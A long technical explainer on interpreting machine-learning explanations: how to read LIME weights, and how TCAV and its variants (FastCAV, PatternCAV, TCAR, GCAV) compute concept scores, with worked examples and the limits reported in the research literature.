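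The proofs guarantee very little at the default settings. The theorem for text requires a number of samples that includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is about 10⁶⁹. Experiments provide better evidence. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with the usual 5,000 samples, and the weights closely matched their predictions. However, those tests used simple models, and the formulas for text and images leave out feature selection, which the software applies to text by default.

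### Reading a line of tabular output

For tabular data, LIME assigns weights to conditions such as "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8". A weight of 0.12 means that the model scored samples in that range 0.12 higher than samples outside it, comparing averages weighted by the kernel. The samples outside the range include those below 1.5 and those above 7.8, so the weight does not show whether low or high values account for the difference.

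The weight does not give the effect of a small increase, and it can have the opposite sign. In the income table, an applicant who earns 20,000 has a weight of −0.07, yet every extra thousand would raise the score. The negative sign means only that the applicant's income range scores below the average of the other ranges. An analyst can find the effect of a small increase by changing the value and running the model once more.

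Rows whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Applicants who earn 26,000 and 39,000 both get a weight of zero for income, although the model's scores for them differ by 0.065. An applicant who earns 24,000 gets −0.07, despite earning only 2,000 less than the first applicant. Analysts can reduce this problem by using narrower ranges, or they can choose not to divide the values into ranges, in which case the weight becomes a slope.

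A LIME weight is a difference between average probabilities. It can be negative, so it is not itself a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) showed LIME's output for a rain forecast to six people who had never used LIME. Two of them concluded that the weights were probabilities because they lay between 0 and 1, and Dieber and Kirrane counted this as correct.

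### Reading a weight as a cause, or as advice

LIME describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk than others, probably because doctors had treated these patients fastest. A correct LIME explanation would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. Someone who took that as a fact about asthma, instead of a flaw in the model, might delay treatment for the patients who need it most.

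Treating the weights as advice is equally risky. In *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring*, Provenzano, Trifirò and colleagues (2020) trained a model on more than 900,000 annual statements from Italian companies to predict which would go bankrupt within a year. They explained its predictions with LIME and SHAP, and suggested that analysts could use the results to see how to reduce a particular firm's probability of bankruptcy.

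LIME's weights are not a sound basis for advising a firm on what to change. A weight compares one range with all the others, so it does not measure the effect of a feasible change. LIME also varies each column independently, while a firm's accounts are connected. For example, repaying a loan out of savings lowers both debt and cash. Even if a change did improve the model's score, the firm might be no safer. A company could sell equipment it needs in order to report more cash, and its score might improve even though the sale made bankruptcy more likely.

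### Reading a weight as a share of the prediction

Provenzano and colleagues also state that LIME has "additivity", meaning that the individual impacts sum to the total. This is true of the surrogate, whose output for the original input is by definition the intercept plus all the weights. But the surrogate's output can differ from the model's, because LIME does not require them to match.

In the shape detector spread over four patches, the weights sum to 0.5. With a very wide kernel, the intercept is about −0.19, so the surrogate's output for the original image is about 0.31, while the model's is 1. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg show that exact agreement between the surrogate and the model is impossible in general, because rows whose values fall in the same ranges share one surrogate but can have different model scores. If the display omits the smaller weights, as it usually does, the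 visible ones need not add up even to the surrogate's output.

Dieber and Kirrane found a case where their model gave a 0.21 probability of rain, but LIME gave afternoon humidity alone a weight of 0.31. All six people they interviewed had trouble with the list of weights, because the numbers did not seem to add up. The figures are consistent, because the weight is a difference between two averages, which can be larger than the prediction for one day, and other features can have negative weights. But it makes no sense to say that humidity accounts for 0.31 of the 0.21, or for any percentage of it.

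The confusion may come partly from the word "additive". LIME's explanations add up across models, as the random forest illustrates, but that doesn't mean the weights in an explanation sum to the prediction.

### Comparing weights between cases

A larger weight in one case than in another does not show that the model relied on the feature more. The income weight is 0.20 for an applicant in the top income range and zero for one in the third, although the model's coefficient for income is the same. The weights differ because each one compares the applicant's income range with the incomes outside it, which differ from range to range.

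Even subtracting one weight from another gives the wrong change in score. Moving from the second range to the third raises the average income by 10,000 and the score by 0.05, but the weights differ by 0.067. With four ranges and a linear model, the difference between weights is always a third too large.

With photographs, the comparison also depends on how the software divides each picture into patches. If a detector needs the whole of a dog's nose, and the nose fills one patch in one picture and two in another, LIME would give the single patch a weight of about 1 and each of the two about 0.5. SP-LIME, which picks representative cases, has the same problem because it ranks features by adding up the sizes of their weights across cases.

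### How SHAP differs

SHAP values do sum to the prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee require a base value plus the SHAP values of all the features to equal the model's output for the case, a property they call local accuracy. SHAP uses Shapley's method for dividing a payment among players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For "not bad", this gives 0.3 to "not" and 0 to "bad", which add up to 0.8 with the base value of 0.5 for the empty text. SHAP also uses a feature's actual value rather than a range. In the income example, where the sampled incomes average 30,000, an applicant who earns 38,000 gets a SHAP value of 0.005 × (38 − 30) = 0.04, but a LIME weight of zero. However, a correct sum doesn't guarantee that each SHAP value is correct. *Local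 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's requirements determine a unique answer only once someone has chosen how to score the model with some features missing, and that this choice also affects the result. Like LIME weights, SHAP values are not a guide to causes in the world.

### What to report beside the weights

An explanation should name the class whose score it explains and give the model's score, the surrogate's score for the same input, and R-squared. The gap between the two scores shows that the weights are not shares of the prediction, and Garreau and von Luxburg treat it as a hint about how reliable the explanation is. People notice these figures when someone explains them. After Dieber and Kirrane told their six participants what R-squared meant, four said it was low and doubted the predictions.

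The report also needs the settings that define the comparison. For a table, these are the boundaries of the ranges and the data used to set them; for an image, the patches and the colour that replaces them; and for a text, whether LIME deletes or replaces words. It should include the kernel width, the number of samples, the method of selecting features, and the spread of each weight over repeated runs, since a single run doesn't show how much the weights vary.

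Most readers will not work out the comparison from a list of settings, so the report should also explain the main weights in words. For an applicant in the top income range, the explanation could read: "Across 5,000 made-up applications, the model scored those with incomes above 40,000 0.20 higher on average than those with lower incomes."

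## How does TCAV turn example images into a score?

To find out whether stripes raise a network's "zebra" score, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and of other things. TCAV uses them to find the direction in a layer's activations that separates the striped photographs from the others. This direction is the concept activation vector, or CAV. TCAV then counts how many zebra photographs would get a higher "zebra" score if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction.

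### Finding the direction for "striped"

The photographs of striped things are the concept set. They could show shirts, awnings or fabrics, and they need not come from the network's training data. Somebody has to find or label them, whereas the comparison set usually consists of random photographs, which are easy to get. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, a concept has about 50 examples on average, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026). *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends slightly more, 60, based on tests of different numbers of examples on three networks.

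The analyst next chooses a layer, runs all the photographs through the network and records that layer's activations. In many image networks, the activations form a grid that follows the layout of the picture. TCAV flattens this grid into one long list, so a stripe at the top of a picture and the same stripe at the bottom affect different entries.

A layer of just two neurons makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose the striped photographs have average activations of (5, 6) and the random ones (2, 2). Each photograph is then a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the two sets form two clouds of points. TCAV trains a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart, which means finding a straight line between them. In a real layer, the line becomes a flat boundary in a space with one dimension per neuron. Either way, the classifier computes

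$$y = v \cdot f_l(x) + b$$

Here f_l(x) is the list of activations that layer l produces for image x, v is a list of weights with one entry per neuron, and b is a constant. The dot means the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. If y is positive, the classifier labels the image as striped.

The weights v form an arrow perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The CAV is this arrow rescaled to a length of 1. If both clouds are round and equally wide, it points from the centre of the random cloud to the centre of the striped one. The centres differ by (3, 4), a distance of 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the boundary is halfway between the centres, b is −5.3. A photograph with activations (5, 5) then gets a y of 1.7 and counts as striped.

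Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. With 120 photographs and 200,000 activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate the photographs it was trained on, so the analyst should test it on others. Kim and colleagues did this and found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for people and objects were more accurate in later layers. High accuracy means that the layer's activations carry information about the concept, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

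Kim and colleagues also inspected a CAV by sorting pictures according to how closely their activations aligned with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the concept set wore suits. A CAV can therefore include things that merely appear with the concept in the examples.

### Counting the zebras that respond

The second stage uses the part of the network above the chosen layer. Let h_{l,k} be the function that takes the activations of layer l and returns the score for class k, here "zebra". The conceptual sensitivity of an image x to concept C is

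$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\bigr) - h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

The fraction is the change in the zebra score when the image's activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The right-hand side gives the same answer without moving the activations. It is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient, which holds the effect of each activation on the score. TCAV doesn't add stripes to the photograph or change it in any other way.

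Kim and colleagues use the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. This choice can matter because a step along the CAV might raise the logit for "zebra" but raise the logit for "tiger" even more. The probability of "zebra" could then fall even though the TCAV sensitivity is positive.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

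$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\bigl|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

X_k is the set of images labelled with class k, and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. Suppose the class has four zebra images, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), from the two-neuron layer.

| Zebra image | Gradient | Gradient · CAV | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 | 1.00 | Yes |
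| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 | Yes |
| C | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.30 + 0.32 | 0.02 | Yes |
| D | (−1, 0.2) | −0.60 + 0.16 | −0.44 | No |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. All three count equally because the formula uses only the sign, even though two are almost zero. A step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.01 for image A, but by only 0.0004 for image B and 0.0002 for image C. Turning the CAV by two degrees towards the first neuron would make the sensitivity of image C negative and reduce the TCAV score to 0.50. Different comparison photographs could easily turn the CAV that far.

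Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose one that replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

S_i is the sensitivity of image i, m is the number of images, and τ_i is the standard deviation of S_i across different choices of example photographs. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and κ controls how steeply it rises. If τ_i is 0.2 for all four zebra images and κ is 1, images A to D contribute 1.00, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.01. The score is then 0.53 instead of 0.75, mainly because images B and C each contribute slightly more than 0.5 instead of 1.

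Each score applies to one concept, one class and one layer. Kim and colleagues calculated scores for every layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and thought that scores from layers near the output showed a more direct influence on the prediction. For zebras, texture concepts such as stripes had an effect in earlier layers.

### Testing the score against chance

A CAV that represents no concept can still produce a high score. If all the images of a class have the same gradient, such as (1, 0.5), a CAV pointing in a random direction gives sensitivities that are either all positive or all negative, so the score is 1 or 0. The average score over many random CAVs is 0.5.

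This is why Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They compare the resulting scores with 0.5 using a t-test, whose statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where T̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and n is the number of runs. The test is two-sided, so a concept can pass with an average well above or well below 0.5. In the version that Wenkmann and Garreau describe, the random batches do not overlap, and the analyst reports the average score. With 60 photographs per batch, 500 runs would need 30,000 random photographs.

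Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two, which would turn the usual threshold of 0.05 into 0.025. This threshold is lenient for a large search. An analyst who tested 20 concepts in each of 10 layers would run 200 tests, and about five would be expected to pass even if no concept had any effect.

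In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the procedure removed at least one misleading result. The "dotted" concept scored high for zebras in one middle layer of GoogLeNet, but its CAVs there failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

A small effect can pass the test. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.515 gives a t of about 3.4 and passes easily. The concept set also stays the same in every run, so if most of the striped photographs show clothing, all 500 CAVs may partly point towards clothing.

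### Comparing stripes with dots

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To distinguish them, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other, which gives a relative CAV. With three textures, they train the classifier for stripes against dotted and meshed images instead of random photographs. Many of their results, including those for zebras, use relative CAVs.

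With the same network and four zebras, suppose that dotted photographs have average activations of (2, 6) in the two-neuron layer, again in a round cloud. The CAV for dots relative to random photographs, which average (2, 2), is (0, 1). The zebras' sensitivities to dots are then 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so dots score 0.75, the same as stripes. The CAV for stripes relative to dots is (1, 0), which gives sensitivities of 1, 0.2, −0.5 and −1 and lowers the score for stripes to 0.50.

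Swapping the two concepts reverses the concept vector, which flips the sign of every sensitivity. The scores for stripes relative to dots and for dots relative to stripes therefore add up to 1, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. A low relative score for stripes may simply mean that dots have a stronger effect.

An analyst who uses a relative CAV changes the comparison set on purpose, but the choice matters just as much when the set is meant to be neutral. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of comparison examples, and they demonstrate an attack that exploits this dependence.

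### Other ways to compute the vector

By default, the original TCAV software finds the boundary with a linear support vector machine, or SVM. This classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets, so the images nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. The software also offers logistic regression, which models the probability that an image belongs to the concept set:

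$$P(\text{striped} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot f_l(x) + b)}}$$

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the correct labels of the example images most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. All the images influence the result, but those far on the correct side of the boundary have little effect.

An analyst can also skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the comparison set from those of the concept set. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this difference-of-means method to work by Tyler Martin in 2019. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives the same vector through regression and calls it PatternCAV. The method fits a separate linear regression for each neuron to predict its activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. Since there are only two labels, the slope for each neuron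 is the difference between its average activations in the two sets.

The FastCAV method of Schmalwasser and colleagues subtracts the average of all the images, striped and random, from the average of the striped ones. In the two-neuron layer with sets of equal size, this is (5, 6) − (3.5, 4) = (1.5, 2), or (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length 1. The result always points in the same direction as the difference of means, because the overall average lies on the line between the two set averages.

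Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV was 46 times faster than an SVM on average. In the image network EVA-02, which has about 900,000 activations per layer, computing a CAV took about 6 seconds with FastCAV and 300 with an SVM. At those speeds, the 500 runs for one concept in one layer would take 51 minutes instead of 42 hours.

FastCAV and the SVM were about equally accurate at telling concept images from random ones. The cosine similarity between their CAVs averaged 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. These angles are small for spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The remaining difference can still change the sign of a sensitivity near zero, but the TCAV results were similar overall. For stripes and the class "lionfish", for example, FastCAV gave a score of 0.78 and the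 SVM 0.73.

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

The direction that best separates two sets is not always the direction in which the concept varies. Suppose the first neuron responds to both stripes and brightness, and the second responds only to brightness. Adding stripes to an image moves its activations along (1, 0). But subtracting the second neuron from the first detects stripes best, because it cancels out the brightness. The classifier's CAV is therefore (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from the direction of stripes.

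This can reverse a TCAV score. If every zebra image has the gradient (0.5, 1), a step in the direction of stripes raises the zebra score at a rate of 0.5, so the TCAV score should be 1. With the classifier's CAV, the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.71 − 1 × 0.71, or about −0.35, for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. The classifier makes no errors, but a step along its CAV also reduces the second neuron's activation, which lowers the zebra score more than the extra stripes raise it.

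The standard formula for separating two clouds with the same spread, Fisher's linear discriminant, shows where the tilt comes from:

$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

μ_C and μ_N are the average activations of the concept set and the comparison set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together within each set. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ turns the vector away from directions with a lot of variation. If the clouds are round, Σ has no effect on the direction, and the formula reduces to the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this to explain why FastCAV can match a classifier, while acknowledging that the assumptions are strong.

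Pahde and colleagues calculated the tilt for a case with two neurons in which the concept affects only the first. Both neurons have independent noise with variance σ², and a further source of noise with variance 1 moves the activations along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). For each unit of weight on the first neuron, the direction with the least noise has this weight on the second:

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\,\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

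If τ is 45 degrees and σ is 0.5, the weight is −0.67, which turns the vector about 34 degrees away from the concept's direction. With no independent noise, the weight is −1, as in the brightness example. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs tend to produce a less noisy direction instead of the concept's own.

The units of the activations matter too. If a neuron's activations become ten times larger, its gradient shrinks to a tenth, since each unit of activation now has a smaller effect. The difference of means for that neuron grows tenfold, so the two changes cancel out and the sensitivity keeps its sign. In an unpenalised logistic regression, however, the neuron's weight also shrinks to a tenth, so its contribution to the sensitivity shrinks to a hundredth, which can change the sign of the total. Rescaling the activations before training would prevent this, but Pahde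 and colleagues say that analysts often neglect it.

They tested both kinds of vector on images for which they could calculate the true direction. In one data set, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, then found the true direction by subtracting each photograph's activations without the timestamp from its activations with it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than an SVM's CAV was, although the SVM was better at separating the two sets. They found the same on their two other controlled data sets.

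Another test used computer-generated birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as the wing or the beak, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. PatternCAV reached the maximum distance in all three networks they tested, while classifier-based CAVs reached it in only one. This is good evidence that PatternCAV detects the dependence more reliably, though the measure ignores direction and treats a score of 0 the same as a score of 1.

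The difference of means removes the influence of brightness only if both sets of images are equally bright on average. If the striped photographs are brighter than the random ones, the extra brightness becomes part of the CAV. For detecting whether an image contains a concept, Pahde and colleagues consider a classifier's vector the better choice, because its strength is separating images.

### Regions instead of directions

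Sometimes no single direction represents the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, no straight line can put both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other, even though a straight line can separate any two classes.

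TCAR uses a classifier with a curved boundary, which can enclose several clusters. Since a curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, TCAR replaces the TCAV score with the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. In a test with bird photographs, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of each species' images that people had labelled as showing a feature, such as a wing colour. The correlation for TCAV scores was 0.52.

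That comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates the share of images that show a feature. TCAR doesn't use the gradient, so its score doesn't show whether the feature affects the prediction. If every photograph of a species shows yellow wings but the network identifies the species by its beak, a TCAR score of 1 for yellow wings and a sensitivity of zero would both be correct.

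## What does a TCAV score mean?

A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes and the class "zebra" means that for 80% of the zebra images, a small step along the stripes vector in the chosen layer would raise the network's zebra score. The TCAV score doesn't measure how large the increase would be, and it doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. Despite its label, the vector may represent something other than stripes, in which case the result isn't about stripes.

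### What the number counts

Every image counts equally in a TCAV score, so the score can be high even when the average effect is negative. Suppose moving along the vector raises the zebra score at a rate of 0.01 for 80 images and lowers it at a rate of 1 for the other 20. The TCAV score is 0.8, but the average sensitivity is about −0.19.

TCAV counts the same images again for each concept, so the scores for different concepts don't have to add up to 1. A class could score 0.8 for stripes, 0.9 for hooves and 0.7 for grass.

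A score of 0.2 means that a step along the vector would raise the class score for only 20% of the images, and would lower it for most of the others. It does not mean that the concept matters only a little. The baseline is the average score of random CAVs, usually about 0.5, which Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call the null in *Explaining Explainability*.

Even an obviously relevant concept may not score near 1. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) calculated scores for the concept "dog" on each of the 1,000 classes of the image network ResNet-50. The dog breeds scored about 0.7 and most other classes about 0.5. The study measured the concept's effect on each class's probability, whereas Kim and colleagues used the raw class score. This may partly explain why the breeds did not score higher. If the network is already sure that a picture shows a dog, the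 breeds' probabilities add up to nearly 1, so a step towards "dog" can hardly raise all of them.

The score also reflects only the effect of a small change to the image's present activations, not the effect of removing the concept. Suppose a network's output for "zebra" rises as stripes become clearer and levels off once they are unmistakable. Photographs of real zebras would all lie on the level part, where slightly clearer stripes make no difference, even though the network would fail to recognize a zebra without stripes.

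### When the score can only be 0 or 1

In the last layers of many networks, the usual reading breaks down. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, give a short proof. If only a linear calculation separates the chosen layer from the class score, the score is

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

where a is the list of activations, w_k holds the weights for class k and b_k is a constant. The gradient is w_k for every image, so all the images have the same sensitivity and a single CAV scores 1 or 0.

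Analysts usually average the scores of many CAVs, which hides this. In one of Aslam and colleagues' tests, 30 CAVs from the last convolutional block of the network Inception had an average score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give exactly these figures. The 0.533 is therefore the share of CAVs that scored 1, not a share of images. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers.

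An average of 0.8 from an earlier layer is ambiguous in a similar way. It could come from 80% of the images responding in every run, or from all of them responding in 80% of the runs. The spread of the scores across runs distinguishes the two cases.

### Encoded in the layer, or used by the network

A TCAV score depends on how the rest of the network uses what a layer encodes, so it can be 0 even when the classifier behind the CAV is perfectly accurate. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the first might record stripes perfectly while the rest of the network uses only the second. The classifier is 100% accurate and the CAV is (1, 0), but the gradient is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is zero for every image. The TCAV score is then 0 because none of the sensitivities are positive, and a reader could mistake this for a strong negative effect. In a real network, the sensitivities would more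 likely be tiny numbers of either sign, which can produce almost any score for a single CAV.

A network can also use a concept that no straight boundary can separate. The classifier then has low accuracy, and the TCAV score describes a vector that has little to do with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this failure easy to detect from the low accuracy. They worry more about a classifier that is accurate because it has learned something that merely accompanies the concept.

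They demonstrated the problem with 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For horses, they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. Then they collected horse-free pictures that this classifier had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other horse-free pictures. Across all the objects, classifiers trained this way, without any pictures of the real object, detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

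The two kinds of vector were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some resemblance was inevitable because the first classifier chose the pictures that trained the second, so 0.62 probably overstates how much of an ordinary CAV comes from an object's surroundings. But other evidence also suggests that CAVs capture surroundings. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images to match the CAV for "car", vegetation and stretches of road appeared. The CAV for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky.

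### The same concept in different layers

An analyst who tests stripes in five layers gets five vectors, all labelled "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues asked whether vectors from different layers can be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later layer are consistent if

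$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

for every possible list of activations a. In other words, adding u early must have the same effect as adding v late, whatever the image.

The ReLU, a common component of neural networks, shows why this fails. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose u adds 2 to a neuron's value just before a ReLU.

| Before the step | After the step | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
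|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same step changes the output by 2, 1 or 0, depending on the image. A single fixed vector v cannot match all three changes.

The general argument starts from the fact that f(a + u) − f(a) has to equal v for every a. If this difference never changes, f must have the same slope at a + u as at a. Its slope then repeats with every step of u, which is possible only if f has the form

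$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

where g is a function that repeats itself with every step of u, M is a non-zero matrix and b is a constant. A purely linear f qualifies, because g can be constant. Nicolson and colleagues do not prove that a trained network could never contain a suitable repeating function, but it would be a strange coincidence if one repeated in exactly the direction of a CAV.

Nicolson and colleagues also looked for consistent vectors by experiment. Starting from a stripes CAV in one layer of ResNet-50, they adjusted a vector in a later layer to match its effect as closely as possible. The adjusted vector still had some error, but less than ordinary stripes CAVs from the later layer, which had less than random vectors. They suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept. Images generated to match the CAV for "car" contained box-like shapes in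 the earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in the later ones.

This definition of consistency is much stricter than TCAV requires. It demands the same effect on every activation for every image, whereas a TCAV score depends only on whether the class score rises. Two inconsistent vectors could easily give the same score, so Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often the scores themselves conflict. For each concept and class, they took the layers with statistically significant scores and calculated

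$$S = \left|\,2\left(\frac{\text{number of layers above the null}}{\text{number of layers}} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

With eight layers, S is 1 if all of them are on the same side of the null, 0.5 if two disagree with the other six, and 0 if they split evenly. If a coin toss decided each layer's side, S would average about 0.27.

The average S was 0.868 for ResNet-50, across 16 concepts and six classes, and 0.841 for a smaller network trained on artificial images. For ResNet-50, this means that roughly 93% of the layers were on the majority side on average. But in 14% of cases for ResNet-50 and 23% for the smaller network, S was 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. An analyst who tests one layer will usually get the majority answer about the direction of the effect, but cannot tell when a case is an exception.

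Low classifier accuracy does not explain the conflicts between layers. In the smaller network, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for one class in one layer and lower it in the next, even though the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones, even though the classifiers were more than 96% accurate throughout.

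Aslam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from the type of classifier. They replaced the SVM with the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV, and compared TCAV scores from layers near the end of a network with those from the penultimate layer. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the two layers' scores. In an Inception network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, agreement for the four layers nearest the penultimate one was 0.95 or higher with the difference of means and between 0.69 and 0.79 with an SVM.

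The result doesn't hold everywhere. For a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, agreement five layers back fell to 0.24 with the difference of means, compared with 0.44 with the SVM. Some of the highest figures are nearly guaranteed by the network's design. Where a network only averages each channel's activations over the image before the penultimate layer, the difference of means passes through that step unchanged, so the two layers should give the same score. The penultimate layer can only give a score of 0 or 1 for each CAV, so using it in place of the others, as Aslam and colleagues suggest, loses the share of images that a TCAV score was meant to measure.

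### Fusing the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by combining the vectors from all layers into a "global" CAV. They train a small network for each layer that compresses its CAVs to a common length and can expand them again. They then train another network to move the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and away from vectors for random images. A final network merges the results into the global CAV. To test a class, they expand the global CAV back into a vector for each layer and calculate TCAV scores as usual.

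The scores became much steadier across layers. For dots and zebras in GoogLeNet, their standard deviation dropped from 0.218 to 0.019. But He and colleagues train the merging network with a penalty on the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, so the drop shows that the training worked and doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

A second penalty, which He and colleagues call the consistency loss, keeps the new vectors close to the original ones. When they removed it, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the scores contained no information about the concept.

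The result also depends on how much weight the analyst gives each part of the training. The figures below are for stripes and zebras in the same GoogLeNet.

| Method | Average score across layers | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TCAV | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| GCAV, default settings | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| GCAV, merging stage with equal penalties for variance and for departing from the original vectors | 0.84 | 0.17 |
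| GCAV, more weight on bringing layers together than on preserving their vectors | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Every row uses the same network, yet stripes appear very important in one row and irrelevant in another. With equal penalties in the merging stage, the scores were almost as unstable as before.

GCAV offered some protection against tampering. He et al. altered the example pictures for "dotted" to make dots look important for zebras. In the layer they attacked, the standard score rose from 0.52 to 0.96 and the GCAV score from 0.38 to 0.49. But averaged over the layers, the GCAV score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, enough to turn an apparent negative effect into a slightly positive one.

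He and colleagues did not test GCAV on a network whose true use of a concept was known. They treat a high score for dots as a mistake because zebras don't have dots, but a network might still respond to dots in some layers. If Nicolson and colleagues are right that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, some of the disagreement between layers reflects the network itself, and GCAV hides it. The steadier scores are convenient for a report, but there is little reason so far to trust them more than a plain list of scores by layer.

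### Concepts that occur together

Entanglement is more serious, because an entangled vector's label is incomplete in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues studied it with a set of artificial images called Elements. Each image contains four objects whose colour, shape and texture the researchers control. In one version, all combinations were equally common. In another, triangles could have any colour, but every red object was a triangle.

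They trained a network on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high as well. Yet this network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it did not need red to identify them.

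The high score comes from the pictures used to define "red". In the second version, pictures full of red shapes are also full of triangles, so the CAV for "red" points partly towards triangles. A step along it raises the score for striped triangles because of their shape.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red. Its perfect accuracy doesn't quite prove this, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in those training images, and the network could have given it a little weight without making a mistake. A TCAV score would be high in either case, so it can't show whether the network uses red.

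A CAV can also encode the absence of other concepts. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from green and blue. A high TCAV score for "red" could therefore mean that the class score falls when green or blue is present. The effect was weaker with more colours, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt it would be as clear in photographs, where concepts rarely exclude one another so completely.

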